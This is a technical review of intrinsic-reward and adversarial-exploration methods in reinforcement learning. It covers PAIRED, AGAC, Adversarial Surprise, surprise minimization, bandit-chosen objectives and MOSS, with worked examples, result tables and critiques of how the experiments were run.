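Suppose an agent earns up to 1 for reaching the goal, and less if it takes longer. The regret is 0 in a maze with no way through, where the protagonist and antagonist both earn 0, and in an easy maze where both earn 0.9. If only the antagonist succeeds, the regret might be 0.4 in a long maze and 0.8 in a short one. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve, much as Alice does with tasks. Alice shows that a task is possible by doing it herself. In PAIRED, the antagonist shows this by solving the maze.

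Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED's protagonist agents on human-designed mazes, using five training runs and ten trials for each. The agents succeeded in 40% of trials in one difficult maze and 18% in another. Agents trained against an adversary that was trained only to make them fail succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random layouts never succeeded. PAIRED prepared agents better for these unfamiliar mazes, but they still failed in most trials.

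Randomness can also mislead this adversary. To reduce noise in the regret estimate, the researchers compare the antagonist's best run with the protagonist's average. If a coin toss decided whether each run scored 1 or 0, two equally skilled agents would each average 0.5, but the antagonist's best of several runs would probably be 1, giving an estimated regret of about 0.5.

### An opponent that predicts the next move

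In AGAC, the method that Flet-Berliac, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic*, introduced, the adversary tries to predict the agent's actions. The agent receives a bonus for actions that the adversary thought unlikely:

bonus = c × [log π(a|s) − log π_adv(a|s)]

Here π is the agent's policy, π_adv is the adversary's prediction, and c is a weight that shrinks during training. If the agent turns left with probability 0.6 and the adversary predicted 0.2, the bracketed term is log 3, or 1.10. If the adversary also predicted 0.6, the term is zero. The adversary learns more slowly than the agent, so its predictions resemble the agent's recent behavior, and the bonus encourages the agent to keep changing what it does. The bonus depends on the agent's actions, so a noisy screen doesn't raise it directly.

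In the nine-room VizDoom map from the ICM experiments, AGAC agents had an average score of 0.96 after 4 million steps, while ICM agents were still at zero. ICM agents caught up by 6 million steps, but RND agents were still at zero after 10 million. AGAC agents also averaged between 0.52 and 0.95 on six MiniGrid tasks where RND agents scored almost nothing.

However, the MiniGrid agents also used counts of the states they visited in each episode. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) reports that without these counts, AGAC succeeded in only one of the MiniGrid environments tested. The VizDoom agents didn't use counts, so their result is better evidence that the adversary itself helps exploration.

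### Models that set problems for other models

Researchers now train language models in a similar way. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) adapts asymmetric self-play from robotics, with one model proposing problems and another solving them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model plays both roles. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward for the proposer, 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. This reward applies only when some attempts succeed and others fail. If two of eight succeed, the reward is 0.75. Unlike Alice, the proposer doesn't have to solve the problem first, because a program can check the answers. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the problems are programs that give the same output every time, which rules out accidental goals like Alice's random lights. Difficulty is still an imperfect guide to what is worth learning. In *Scaling Self-Play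 with Self-Guidance* (2026), the problems got worse over long training runs when the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's performance. *GASP* (2026) bases its problems on difficult real ones, which raised the success rate within 20 attempts on a coding benchmark by 2.5% compared with unguided self-play.

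## Can a contest over surprise avoid both noise and dark rooms?

In asymmetric self-play, Alice can beat Bob with any random image that Bob can't reproduce. Adversarial Surprise (Fickinger et al., 2021) makes two policies, Explore and Control, compete over surprise instead of over reaching a particular state. They take turns moving the same agent. Control is rewarded more when the agent's observations are familiar, and Explore when they aren't. Only observations from Control's turn count, so Explore gains little from noise that Control can quickly switch off or leave. Control can stay in a dark room only until Explore's next turn, when Explore can move the agent elsewhere.

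### How the contest works

Each episode begins with an empty record of observations, as in SMiRL. Explore acts for a fixed number of steps, then Control does, and they alternate until the episode ends. In most of the MiniGrid tests, each turn lasted 32 steps and each policy had two turns per episode. In Atari and Doom, Explore had 64 steps per turn and Control had 128.

A density model fitted to the record gives each observation o a probability p(o). Control's reward at a step is log p(o), which is SMiRL's reward applied to what the agent sees. Explore receives the negative of Control's total, as a single reward on the last step of its own turn:

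R_Control = Σ log p(oₜ)

R_Explore = −Σ log p(oₜ)

The sum covers only the second half of Control's turn. If the turn lasts 32 steps, surprise doesn't count for the first 16, so Control can, for example, cross a noisy room to reach a switch without a penalty. Explore gets no reward for surprise during its own turn, so it has to leave the agent somewhere that will still be surprising after Control's first 16 steps.

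The density model is simple. For Atari and Doom, the researchers shrank the last four frames to 20 by 20 pixels each and fitted a separate normal distribution to each of the 1,600 pixels. In MiniGrid, the model stored how often each of 12 possible contents had appeared in each cell of the agent's view, which worked significantly better there than normal distributions. Explore and Control are separate neural networks. Each receives the last four observations, the density model's parameters and the current step number.

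Fickinger and colleagues describe the record in two ways. In their pseudocode, it includes every observation, but in their appendix, it includes only those from the second half of Control's turn. The difference could affect what Explore learns, because if the record includes Explore's observations, Explore can influence what Control later finds surprising as well as where Control starts.

### One episode in a room of flashing lights

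Suppose a room has four lights and a switch that freezes them. Until they are frozen, each light takes one of four colors at random at every step. Explore moves the agent from a quiet room into this one and stops far from the switch. Control then takes over and has 16 steps before surprise counts.

If the record already holds 16 observations of the lights, with each color equally common, each light has a surprise of 2 bits, or 8 bits for all four. If Control leaves the lights flashing, it receives about 8 bits of surprise at every step, or 128 bits over the 16 steps that count.

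If Control reaches the switch in time, each light keeps its color. The first frozen image has a surprise of 8 bits, but the model raises the probability of those colors each time they appear. Surprise falls to 2.8 bits by the last step, and the total is 73 bits. Pressing the switch therefore raises Control's reward from −128 to −73 and lowers Explore's from 128 to 73.

On its next turn, Explore can restart the lights or look for another room. A place that worked before will earn Explore less once Control has learned the way from there to the switch. Explore then does better by finding a place where Control can't reduce surprise in time, which gives Control something new to learn.

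### The coverage theorem

The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, this contest takes the agent close to every state in its environment. They assume that each observation identifies its state, so observation entropy equals state entropy plus average emission entropy. They define a dark room as a state with the lowest emission entropy.

Let T be the length of Control's turn. Let d(s, s′) be the number of steps the agent needs to travel between s and s′ with certainty, in whichever direction takes longer. The theorem requires every state s to have a dark room s′ with d(s, s′) ≤ T, and Control must be able to reach a dark room in exactly T steps. In other words, a calm state is always within reach, and the agent can always leave it again. The two policies then play the game

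max over Explore, min over Control: H(o_T)

where o_T is the observation at the end of Control's turn. If both play optimally, then for every state s there is a state s′ that the agent visits with positive probability and for which d(s, s′) ≤ T.

The argument starts with Control, which can always finish its turn in a dark room. The average emission entropy at that point is then a constant, C, however noisy the rest of the world is:

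H(o_T) = C + H(s_T)

Explore can raise only the last term, the entropy of the states where Control finishes. It does this by leaving the agent in different parts of the map, so that Control ends up in different dark rooms. Every state lies within T steps of a dark room, so an agent that visits all the dark rooms comes within T steps of every state.

Suppose a map has four dark rooms with no noise, so far apart that Control can reach only one of them from any given place. A screen with 10 bits of noise is next to one of the rooms. The table gives the entropy at the end of Control's turn.

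| Where Explore leaves the agent | Emission entropy (bits) | State entropy (bits) | Explore's objective (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the screen every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near two of the dark rooms, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Near all four dark rooms, equally often | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| At the screen, if Control can't get away in time | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An ordinary novelty seeker would choose the noisy screen. Explore does better by spreading its visits, unless Control cannot leave the screen before its turn ends. In that case, the noise attracts Explore as strongly as it does any other novelty seeker.

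In a 2021 workshop abstract, Fickinger and colleagues write that the game pushes the agent to "fully explore" the underlying states, but the theorem guarantees less. If one dark room is within 32 steps of every other place on the map, an agent with 32-step turns could stay in that room forever and still satisfy the theorem's guarantee.

The proof also assumes that Explore decides how the agent's final positions are spread over the dark rooms, although Control makes the last move. Where Control can reach two dark rooms, it can keep state entropy down by always choosing the same one. This weakens the claim that the game maximizes state entropy more than the claim about coverage, because Control still has to go to a particular dark room when Explore leaves the agent close to only that one.

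High state entropy doesn't guarantee that the agent learns much, either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives a three-state example in which every policy that maximizes state entropy settles in an uninformative random state.

### Games that break the assumptions

The researchers built their MiniGrid rooms to match the theorem's setting, but the agent sees only a small window of the grid, so two empty rooms can look identical. If all four dark rooms in the table looked alike, Explore's objective would be 0 in each of the first three rows, and Explore would gain nothing by visiting more dark rooms. *Pitfall!* has many similar rooms and would cause the same problem. A limited view also lets Control avoid surprise by turning to face a wall, as a SMiRL agent can.

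Many games also involve changes that the agent can't undo. In *Breakout*, a broken brick stays broken. In *Space Invaders*, the aliens keep moving down towards the player, so the agent can't return to an earlier state even if it finds shelter. The theorem does not apply to these games, and only experiments can show whether the method works in them.

The theorem also concerns entropy over all of the agent's visits, whereas in training the record starts empty in each episode. A dark room that Control last used in an earlier episode is therefore as surprising as one it has never seen. Explore gains from variety only within an episode, and in the MiniGrid tests an episode contained just two of Control's turns.

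### Rooms visited and switches pressed

Fickinger and colleagues compared Adversarial Surprise with RND, SMiRL and asymmetric self-play, training all four with the same learning algorithm. For the first test, they generated MiniGrid maps that combined empty rooms with rooms where lights changed color at random. They counted the rooms that each agent visited over all of training and within a single episode.

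Adversarial Surprise agents visited all four rooms over the course of training, and significantly more rooms per episode than agents trained with the other methods. The lights distracted RND agents, and random goals hindered asymmetric self-play. SMiRL agents stayed in the empty rooms or faced a wall. These results match the theory, but the map has only four rooms. Every agent that reaches the fourth room gets the maximum score, so the test can't show how the method would do on a larger map.

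Unlike RND and asymmetric self-play agents, Adversarial Surprise agents also learned to press a switch that stopped the flashing. They pressed it only about as often as SMiRL agents did, so the contest had no advantage over plain surprise minimization here, at least in its standard form.

Adversarial Surprise agents did press the switch more often than SMiRL agents when the researchers cleared the record after each pair of turns instead of after each episode. In the example with four lights, an empty record would make the frozen colors familiar almost immediately, so pressing the switch would be rewarded sooner. However, clearing the record this often also removes Explore's reward for leading Control to a different dark room, and that reward produces coverage in the theorem. A designer may have to choose between more control and more exploration.

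Turn length also matters. Fickinger and colleagues varied it in MiniGrid and found that 8 to 16 steps worked best, although their main MiniGrid tests used 32. In a very short turn, Explore can't take the agent far, and Control may not have time to find a calm state. The best length presumably depends on the size of the map, so it needs tuning for each environment.

### Learning to lock the door

Another test used two rooms, one noisy and one dark, with a door between them that changed position every episode. The agent started in the noisy room with the door open. Control acted for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control for another 32.

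At first the agent moved at random. Control then learned to find the door and enter the dark room during its first turn, which a SMiRL agent could also learn to do. Explore responded by taking the agent back to the point in the noisy room farthest from the door. From there, Control couldn't get back to the dark room before surprise began to count.

Control responded by entering the dark room in its first turn and closing the door to lock the agent in. This made it harder for Explore to reach the noisy room and make Control's second turn surprising. An agent trained only to minimize surprise would have little reason to close the door, because nothing would take it out of the dark room.

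The new behaviors appeared in short bursts, separated by long periods with little visible change. The researchers take this as evidence that the contest creates its own series of harder tasks. The example is clear, but it comes from a tiny world built for the purpose, with only two behaviors to discover.

The locked door also shows how the method's two aims can conflict. The coverage theorem requires that the agent can always leave a dark room within one turn. If Control can prevent this, the agent explores less as it gets better at control.

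### Game scores without a task reward

The researchers then trained agents on four Atari games, *Freeway*, *Berzerk*, *Assault* and *Space Invaders*, and on the VizDoom task where the player has to dodge fireballs. The agents received only intrinsic rewards, and the researchers used the game score to measure what the agents had learned. They argue that these games should suit the method because players have to make progress while avoiding sudden death.

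In the paper's first version (July 2021), Adversarial Surprise agents scored higher than the others across these games. They learned to shoot enemies, hide behind barriers and cross the road in *Freeway*. SMiRL agents did well in *Freeway*, where avoiding surprise largely means avoiding cars, but elsewhere they tended to hide from enemies. A later section compares the *Freeway* result with a conflicting one.

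A revised version from December 2021 added AGAC, in which the agent earns a bonus for actions that an adversary fails to predict. It also changed some of the results:

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Methods compared | RND, SMiRL, asymmetric self-play | The same three and AGAC |
| Atari games where Adversarial Surprise led | All four | Three of four |
| Runs behind each Atari curve | Three | Five, according to the caption |
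| Doom results | Game score | Game score and positions visited |
| Test of turn length | None | Best at 8 to 16 steps in MiniGrid |

Fickinger and colleagues argue that noise can raise AGAC's bonus indirectly, because the adversary has trouble predicting an action from a very noisy observation. In their Doom experiments, AGAC agents scored lower than Adversarial Surprise agents.

The new Doom test recorded where the agents went during the first 1,000 training steps. Adversarial Surprise agents reached every position on the line the player moves along, while RND agents missed both ends and SMiRL agents missed the right end. If these were individual game steps, though, the agents would have completed only about five rounds of the contest. The difference would then reflect behavior very early in training rather than what the agents had learned by the end.

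The choice of games limits what the scores can show. The researchers lacked the computing power to test more than four Atari games, but they report every game they tested, so they did not hide failures. All four involve avoiding danger, and none requires the long searches that make *Montezuma's Revenge* hard.

How they chose the runs is also a problem. In the appendix to both versions, they say they trained each method six times and compared only the three best runs, as a measure of best-case performance. The later caption instead gives five runs.

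Keeping the best runs favors methods with erratic results. Suppose one method scores 100, 90, 80, 10, 10 and 10, while another scores 60 every time. The erratic method averages only 50, but its best three runs average 90. The error bars on such a graph also leave out the failed runs, so they are a poor measure of how reliable a method is.

### Is the training stable?

Hugessen and colleagues object that adversarial training of this kind tends to be unstable. This is plausible because each policy's reward depends on what the other has learned. If Explore starts using a new room, Control's old habits may stop working, and while Control adapts, it may forget how to handle the previous room. The theorem doesn't cover this problem because it applies to two policies that already play optimally.

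Hugessen and colleagues raise the objection in their review of earlier work but don't test it, and their experiments don't include Adversarial Surprise. The original Atari graphs can't show whether the objection is right either, because they leave out half of the runs.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) came closest to an independent replication of Adversarial Surprise in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They ran the method on 12 simulated robot tasks, four each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, with 12 runs per task and none excluded. The agents first trained without any task reward, then practised each task for 100,000 steps with a reward. The researchers tested the contest's two policies separately, under the names Alice and Bob, which appear to stand for Explore and Control.

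The table gives average scores over the four tasks for each robot. Zhao and colleagues built their method, MOSS, on CIC, which rewards an agent for learning skills that reach varied states.

| Method | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Surprise, Alice | 556 | 410 | 130 |
| Adversarial Surprise, Bob | 579 | 420 | 141 |
| RND | 554 | 648 | 102 |
| CIC | 783 | 524 | 145 |
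| MOSS | 791 | 676 | 150 |

Each of the two policies beat RND on 6 of the 12 tasks, including all four arm tasks. Bob had the best score of any method on one arm task. RND was well ahead on the four-legged robot.

Adversarial Surprise did worse when Zhao and colleagues tested the agents before any practice on the tasks. Bob averaged 54 on the walker tasks and 153 on the four-legged robot, while RND averaged 228 and 457. Fickinger and colleagues had reported strong results in this kind of test in games, but that advantage did not carry over to these robots.

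The results only partly support the stability objection. On the arm tasks, Adversarial Surprise's scores varied two to three times as much between runs as RND's. On the legged robots, the variation was within the range of other methods without an adversary.

These tasks are also poorly suited to the purpose of Adversarial Surprise. They contain no randomness, so there was no noise to distract RND and little unpredictability for Control to reduce. Testing the policies separately may have further disadvantaged the method, because Fickinger and colleagues measured the agent's performance over both policies' turns. The comparison is therefore evidence against Adversarial Surprise as a general way to prepare an agent for new tasks, but it doesn't test the claim that the contest protects an agent from noise.

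Zhao and colleagues also question whether the two policies need to compete. MOSS uses one network with two sets of skills. It rewards surprise in the first half of each episode and avoiding surprise in the second, but never rewards one set of skills for making the other fail. Because the two halves share a network and its data, MOSS needed 2 million pretraining steps, compared with 4 million for the two policies of Adversarial Surprise.

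MOSS scored higher than both of those policies on 11 of the 12 tasks. Much of its lead comes from CIC, which did better than Adversarial Surprise on most tasks without any reward for avoiding surprise. A fairer test of the contest would use the same measure of surprise and the same kind of network for both methods, and run them in rooms with flashing lights.

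## Which objective suits which game, and can an agent choose for itself?

Novelty seeking generally suits static games, and surprise minimization suits unstable ones. But a designer may not know which kind an unfamiliar game is, and many games have both calm and chaotic parts. Berseth and colleagues proposed a way to measure the difference using trained agents. Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that makes a similar measurement while it learns and uses the result to choose its objective.

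### The entropy gap

Berseth and colleagues estimated the state entropy of three agents in each game: a SMiRL agent, an RND agent and an agent acting at random. In a stable game, random actions rarely take the agent far from its start, so its entropy is only slightly above SMiRL's, while RND's is much higher. In an unstable game, the random agent's entropy is already high because the game changes around it. RND can then add little, but SMiRL can remove a lot. The relative entropy gap is the sum of the two differences:

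gap = (H_RND − H_random) + (H_SMiRL − H_random)

A negative gap indicates an unstable game. The first three rows below are environments where the researchers also tested SMiRL's skill, and the other six are Atari games.

| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (VizDoom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| *Tetris* | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover (VizDoom) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
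| *Assault* | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| *Carnival* | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| *River Raid* | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| *Gravitar* | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| *Berzerk* | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The researchers expected SMiRL to do well in the first three environments and poorly in most Atari games. By the same reasoning, *Assault* and *Space Invaders* should suit surprise minimization, and *Berzerk* should suit novelty seeking.

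The sign of the gap is easier to interpret than its size. In *Tetris*, the density model describes full or empty cells, whereas in VizDoom it describes continuous pixel values, whose entropy can be negative. A gap of −43.4 in DefendTheLine therefore doesn't mean that game is four times as unstable as *Tetris*.

A gap near zero can also have several causes. In *Gravitar*, one trained agent raised entropy by 30.8 and the other lowered it by 26.5, so both objectives had a large effect. In *River Raid*, both agents moved entropy in the wrong direction, which suggests that training failed. A designer also has to train both agents to calculate the gap, and could then watch them play instead.

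Fickinger and colleagues later published Atari scores that allow a rough check of these predictions. Their SMiRL agents, which tended to hide from enemies, did poorly in *Berzerk*, as the gap predicts, but also in *Assault* and *Space Invaders*, where it predicts they would do well. Berseth and colleagues had also seen their agent hide in *Assault*, on the left of the screen, although it was good at shooting ships. The two teams used different learning algorithms, so their agents may have learned different habits. A negative gap also shows only that an agent can make the game more predictable, which hiding may do without earning many points.

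### Letting a bandit choose

Hugessen and colleagues treat the choice of objective as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide the coins between trying each machine and playing the best one so far. Here there are two machines, seeking surprise and avoiding it. The program works as follows:

1. Before training, it runs a random agent for some episodes and averages the entropy of the states in each episode. Call this average H_random.
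2. At the start of each episode, the bandit picks an objective. The agent's reward is −log p(s) if it is to seek surprise and log p(s) if it is to avoid it.
3. At the end of the episode, the program calculates the entropy H of the states the agent visited and gives the bandit the feedback

f = |H − H_random| / |H_random|

A random agent can't respond to what it sees, so it has no control over entropy. The researchers take a large difference between its entropy and the trained agent's, in either direction, as a sign that the trained agent has control.

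Suppose the random agent's entropy is 10. If the agent's entropy is 9 when it avoids surprise, the feedback is 0.1. If its entropy is 16 when it seeks surprise, the feedback is 0.6, so the bandit learns to choose surprise-seeking more often.

The bandit also has to keep testing the other objective, because the agent may get better at it, so it adds a bonus of √(log t / N) to each objective's average feedback. Here t is the number of episodes so far and N is the number that used that objective. The table shows the bandit's state after 100 episodes.

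| Objective | Episodes | Average feedback | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid surprise | 5 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| Seek surprise | 95 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

The bandit picks the higher total, so the agent avoids surprise in the next episode. If the feedback stays at 0.1, the bandit returns to seeking surprise after four such episodes. The experiments used a larger bonus, with a coefficient of √2 or 2.

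This method is closely related to the entropy gap. In the example, the gap would be (16 − 10) + (9 − 10), or +5, which also favors novelty. The two rules agree whenever each objective moves entropy in the intended direction. If an objective moves entropy the wrong way, as seems to have happened in *River Raid*, the bandit can reward the failure. If an agent trained to avoid surprise raised entropy from 10 to 14, it would earn feedback of 0.4, the same as if it had lowered entropy to 6.

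One neural network learns both objectives. It takes the bandit's choice of objective as input, along with the state and the density model, so it can learn different behavior for each objective.

### What the adaptive agent chose

Hugessen and colleagues trained the agent for 10 million steps in each environment, with five runs, and never gave it the task reward. They compared it with a pure novelty seeker, a pure surprise minimizer, a random agent and an agent trained on the task reward. Maze and Butterflies each came in a 10×10 and a 32×32 version.

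| Environment | Objective the bandit settled on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Seek surprise | Found the goal consistently |
| Butterflies, 32×32 | Avoid surprise | Caught more than half of the butterflies |
| Butterflies, 10×10 | Seek surprise | Learned to avoid the butterflies |
| *Tetris* | Avoid surprise | Survived to the 200-step limit |

In three of the four rows, the bandit's choice led to good play. In *Tetris*, avoiding surprise was a better learning signal than the task reward. Neither fixed objective did well in both Maze and *Tetris*, so the ability to choose was useful here.

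The researchers then used the five MinAtar games, which they had not picked for their entropy. The bandit consistently chose the objective that changed entropy more, though in some games the difference was small. The adaptive agent scored about as well as the agent trained on the task reward in *Freeway*, and it also did well in *Breakout*. In *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, the agent trained on the task reward had about the same entropy as the random agent. Entropy hardly distinguishes good play from random play in these games, so the bandit can't find good play by looking for a change in entropy.

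In the original Atari version of *Freeway*, the adaptive agent scored slightly higher than the novelty seeker and lower than the agent trained on the task reward. The surprise minimizer scored zero. Hugessen and colleagues suggest that mixing the two objectives may produce behavior that neither produces alone, but a small lead in one game with five runs is weak evidence for this.

### When the easiest change is the wrong one

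The 10×10 Butterflies map shows a flaw in the feedback, because butterflies are so close together that a random agent catches most of them by accident. The random agent's entropy is already low, so catching the rest changes it little. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Map | Random entropy | Avoiding surprise | Seeking surprise | Bandit's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few butterflies | 10 | 6 (feedback 0.40) | 10.5 (feedback 0.05) | Avoid surprise |
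| Many butterflies | 6.5 | 6 (feedback 0.08) | 9 (feedback 0.38) | Seek surprise |

On the crowded map, the bandit picks the objective that makes the agent dodge butterflies, so the agent catches fewer than it would by acting at random.

Hugessen and colleagues confirmed this by varying the number of butterflies on the 32×32 map. The agent caught nearly all of them when there were very few, avoided them when there were a great many, and switched back and forth in between, where both objectives changed entropy by about the same amount. They conclude that their agent achieves high task rewards in all the simple environments, but that isn't true of the crowded maps. The bandit did what its feedback rewarded, since dodging butterflies on a crowded map takes control, but the feedback has no information about which kind of control the designer wants.

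Entropy also doesn't always show whether an agent is learning. An example in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* has a start state and two final states, 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know whether it is in world 0 or world 1. The action TEST always leads to the final state that matches the world, so the agent learns which world it is in. The action RANDOM leads to either final state with equal probability, so the agent learns nothing from it. Over many episodes, RANDOM produces the highest state entropy, so an entropy maximizer never chooses TEST.

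The bandit would not help, because it measures entropy one episode at a time. Every episode contains the start state and one final state, whichever action the agent takes, so the entropy is always the same and the bandit gets feedback of 0 for both objectives.

The bandit is also limited to one choice of objective per episode. If a map has a maze on one side and butterflies on the other, the agent must either seek surprise in both areas or avoid it in both. Hugessen and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting the agent change its objective at any time.

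### Switching halfway through every episode

MOSS, which Zhao and colleagues compared with Adversarial Surprise, switches from seeking surprise to avoiding it halfway through each episode, whatever the game is like. They give the example of a household robot that no single objective would suit, because it does routine chores but may also have to put out a fire.

MOSS measures surprise by comparing each transition (a state and the next one) with the most similar transitions in a batch of past experience. If d is the average distance to them, the reward is log(1 + d) in the first half and −log(1 + d) in the second. The policy also receives a list of 64 numbers that selects a skill, redrawn every 50 steps. The numbers lie between 0 and 1 for skills that seek surprise and between −1 and 0 for skills that avoid it, so the network can tell the two sets apart. Drawing both sets from the same range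 gave much worse results.

The even split was a default, and the researchers also tested other ratios on the two-legged walker. The table gives the average score over the walker's four tasks, after training with a task reward. CIC, the method MOSS is built on, amounts to seeking surprise all the time.

| Share of each episode spent seeking surprise | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 782 |
| 40% | 785 |
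| 50% (MOSS) | 791 |
| 60% | 821 |
| 70% | 813 |
| 100% (CIC) | 783 |

A mixture with slightly more novelty seeking did best, although the differences came almost entirely from two tasks, flipping and running. The benefit of avoiding surprise is also hard to see in the skills themselves. On the four-legged robot, before any practice, the skills trained to avoid surprise scored 45 at running, while those trained to seek it scored 370. The surprise-avoiding skills also did far worse on the other three tasks.

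Avoiding surprise may be more useful in noisy environments. When Zhao and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the walker's actions, CIC's scores fell, while those of MOSS hardly changed. They also compared MOSS with a version of CIC that only avoided surprise, using two VizDoom games with enemies. MOSS averaged 510 against the other agent's 462 in DefendTheLine, and about 63,500 against 51,800 in TakeCover, excluding the top and bottom 10% of scores. Both games have a negative gap in the Berseth and colleagues table, so they should favor pure surprise minimization, but MOSS, which mixes the two objectives, still scored higher. However, the agents had already trained with the task reward, which may have favored the one with more varied skills.

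Zhao and colleagues also tried an adaptive version. It tracks how much the network's estimates of future reward vary between skills, and switches objective when that variation has grown by more than 10% for the other set. On the four-legged robot, it scored higher than the fixed schedule on three of four tasks:

| Task | Fixed schedule | Adaptive switching |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 674 | 687 |
| Run | 485 | 512 |
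| Stand | 911 | 869 |
| Walk | 635 | 758 |

Only the gain in walking is large compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The researchers kept the fixed schedule because the 10% threshold needed tuning for each robot and the method took extra computation. No experiment has compared MOSS with the bandit directly. MOSS keeps both sets of skills ready for a later task. The bandit usually settles on one objective and can play well without receiving any task reward.

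### The disagreement over *Freeway*

Two studies report conflicting results for *Freeway*. Fickinger and colleagues found that surprise minimization worked well, and they report that novelty seeking can get the agent killed and lower its score. In Hugessen and colleagues' experiments, surprise minimization scored zero, while novelty seeking did nearly as well as their adaptive agent.

SMiRL's high score is harder to explain than a score of zero would be. Fickinger and colleagues attribute it to avoiding cars, but a chicken that never steps onto the road also avoids every car, and it scores zero. Standing still also keeps the chicken's part of the screen unchanged, so one would expect a good surprise minimizer to do that.

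The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Fickinger and colleagues | Hugessen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | PPO | DQN |
| Images used to measure surprise | Four frames of 20×20 pixels | DQN's standard input, four frames of 84×84 pixels |
| Record of past states cleared | After each lost life | After each episode |
| Novelty seeker | RND, based on all of training | −log p(s), based on the current episode |
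| Runs | Best three of six, or five according to a caption | Five |

Hugessen and colleagues also normalized the rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by the standard deviation. Clearing the record after a lost life probably made no difference in *Freeway*, where a car knocks the chicken back but doesn't take a life.

Image size and the choice of runs could together explain the result. At 20×20 pixels, the chicken is about one pixel in size, so crossing the road adds very little surprise. The surprise minimizer would then gain almost nothing by standing still, and some runs might learn to cross by chance. If three runs out of six did so, keeping the best three would make a mixed result look strong. This is a conjecture, and no study appears to have isolated the cause. A direct test would train SMiRL with both algorithms at both image sizes and report every run.

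The difference between the two novelty-seeking agents may also matter. RND's reward fades over training, whereas the other agent's resets each episode, so it keeps rewarding the agent for moving the chicken to new places, including some on the far side of the road.

### One reward instead of two

Furutanpey and Dustdar's recent method, PRIME, tries to avoid choosing between the objectives by using the single reward described earlier, information gain minus a penalty for randomness. They object that the bandit and MOSS change the agent's reward even when the environment stays the same, which can disrupt learning. But both methods give the network the current objective, which weakens this objection.

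PRIME was tested on 10×10 versions of Butterflies and Maze, with 15 runs per method. The Maze column gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal, measured over its best 20 consecutive episodes.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Maze, best stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
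| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

PRIME did reasonably well with the same settings in both the maze and Butterflies, but so did plain RND, which beat PRIME in the maze and was only slightly worse in Butterflies. RND also caught more butterflies than SMiRL, which weakens the idea that novelty-seeking agents in general fail at Butterflies. Hugessen and colleagues tested that idea with only one kind of novelty reward.

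It is also doubtful that PRIME caught butterflies to reduce randomness. The penalty for randomness was off in about 70% of training batches in Butterflies and 94% in Maze, and Furutanpey and Dustdar themselves describe the agent in Butterflies as a novelty seeker. In that game, PRIME estimated information gain by counting combinations of the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies left. Each catch therefore opened up new combinations to explore, so the agent's success depended on a person deciding to count the remaining butterflies.

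In the maze, PRIME's success rate fell to 0.04 by the end of training, and success rates with the other intrinsic rewards collapsed similarly. The theory predicts this, since an agent has nothing left to learn from a maze it has fully explored. The PRIME paper suggests saving the agent at its peak and training it further on a task. It does not compare PRIME with the bandit or MOSS.

Another approach is to seek variety only where the agent controls it. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) derives this from empowerment, arguing that an empowered agent maximizes the entropy of its future states under the constraint that it can control them. For one step, the mutual information between an action A and the next state S′ is

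I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Suppose an agent has two buttons. If each button tosses a fair coin, the next state has 1 bit of entropy, but the agent's choice has no effect on it, so the mutual information between the choice and the next state is 1 − 1 = 0. If one button opens a red door and the other a blue one, and the agent presses them equally often, the next state again has 1 bit of entropy, but the choice determines the outcome, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Mutual information increases with the variety of outcomes and decreases with randomness the agent can't control, so the agent doesn't need a bandit to choose between seeking variety and avoiding randomness. However, it doesn't measure which outcomes are worth controlling. An agent can show control by catching butterflies or by dodging them, even though only catching them scores points.

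## How should an intrinsic reward be weighed against the game's score?

An agent that can control its surroundings may still do the wrong thing with them, like dodging butterflies when only catching them scores points. If a designer can supply a score, the agent can learn from both kinds of reward. The usual method is to add them:

r = r_task + λ r_intrinsic

Aubret and colleagues describe this weighted sum as the main way to combine the two, and a later survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), still lists it as common. The weight λ sets how many points a unit of intrinsic reward is worth. An agent can score fewer points if the weight is too large or too small.

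### Two corridors

Suppose an agent has 20 steps per episode and starts between two corridors. The left corridor is empty except for a chest at the far end, worth 10 points. The right corridor has a coin worth 1 point just inside, and its lights flicker at random. Each step in the left corridor earns an intrinsic reward of 1 while the corridor is new and 0 once it is familiar. A step in the right corridor always earns 0.5, because the lights never become familiar. The table gives the total reward the agent can expect, counting the chest only once the agent has found it.

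| Weight λ | Left, unexplored | Right | Left, familiar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | Takes the coin and never finds the chest |
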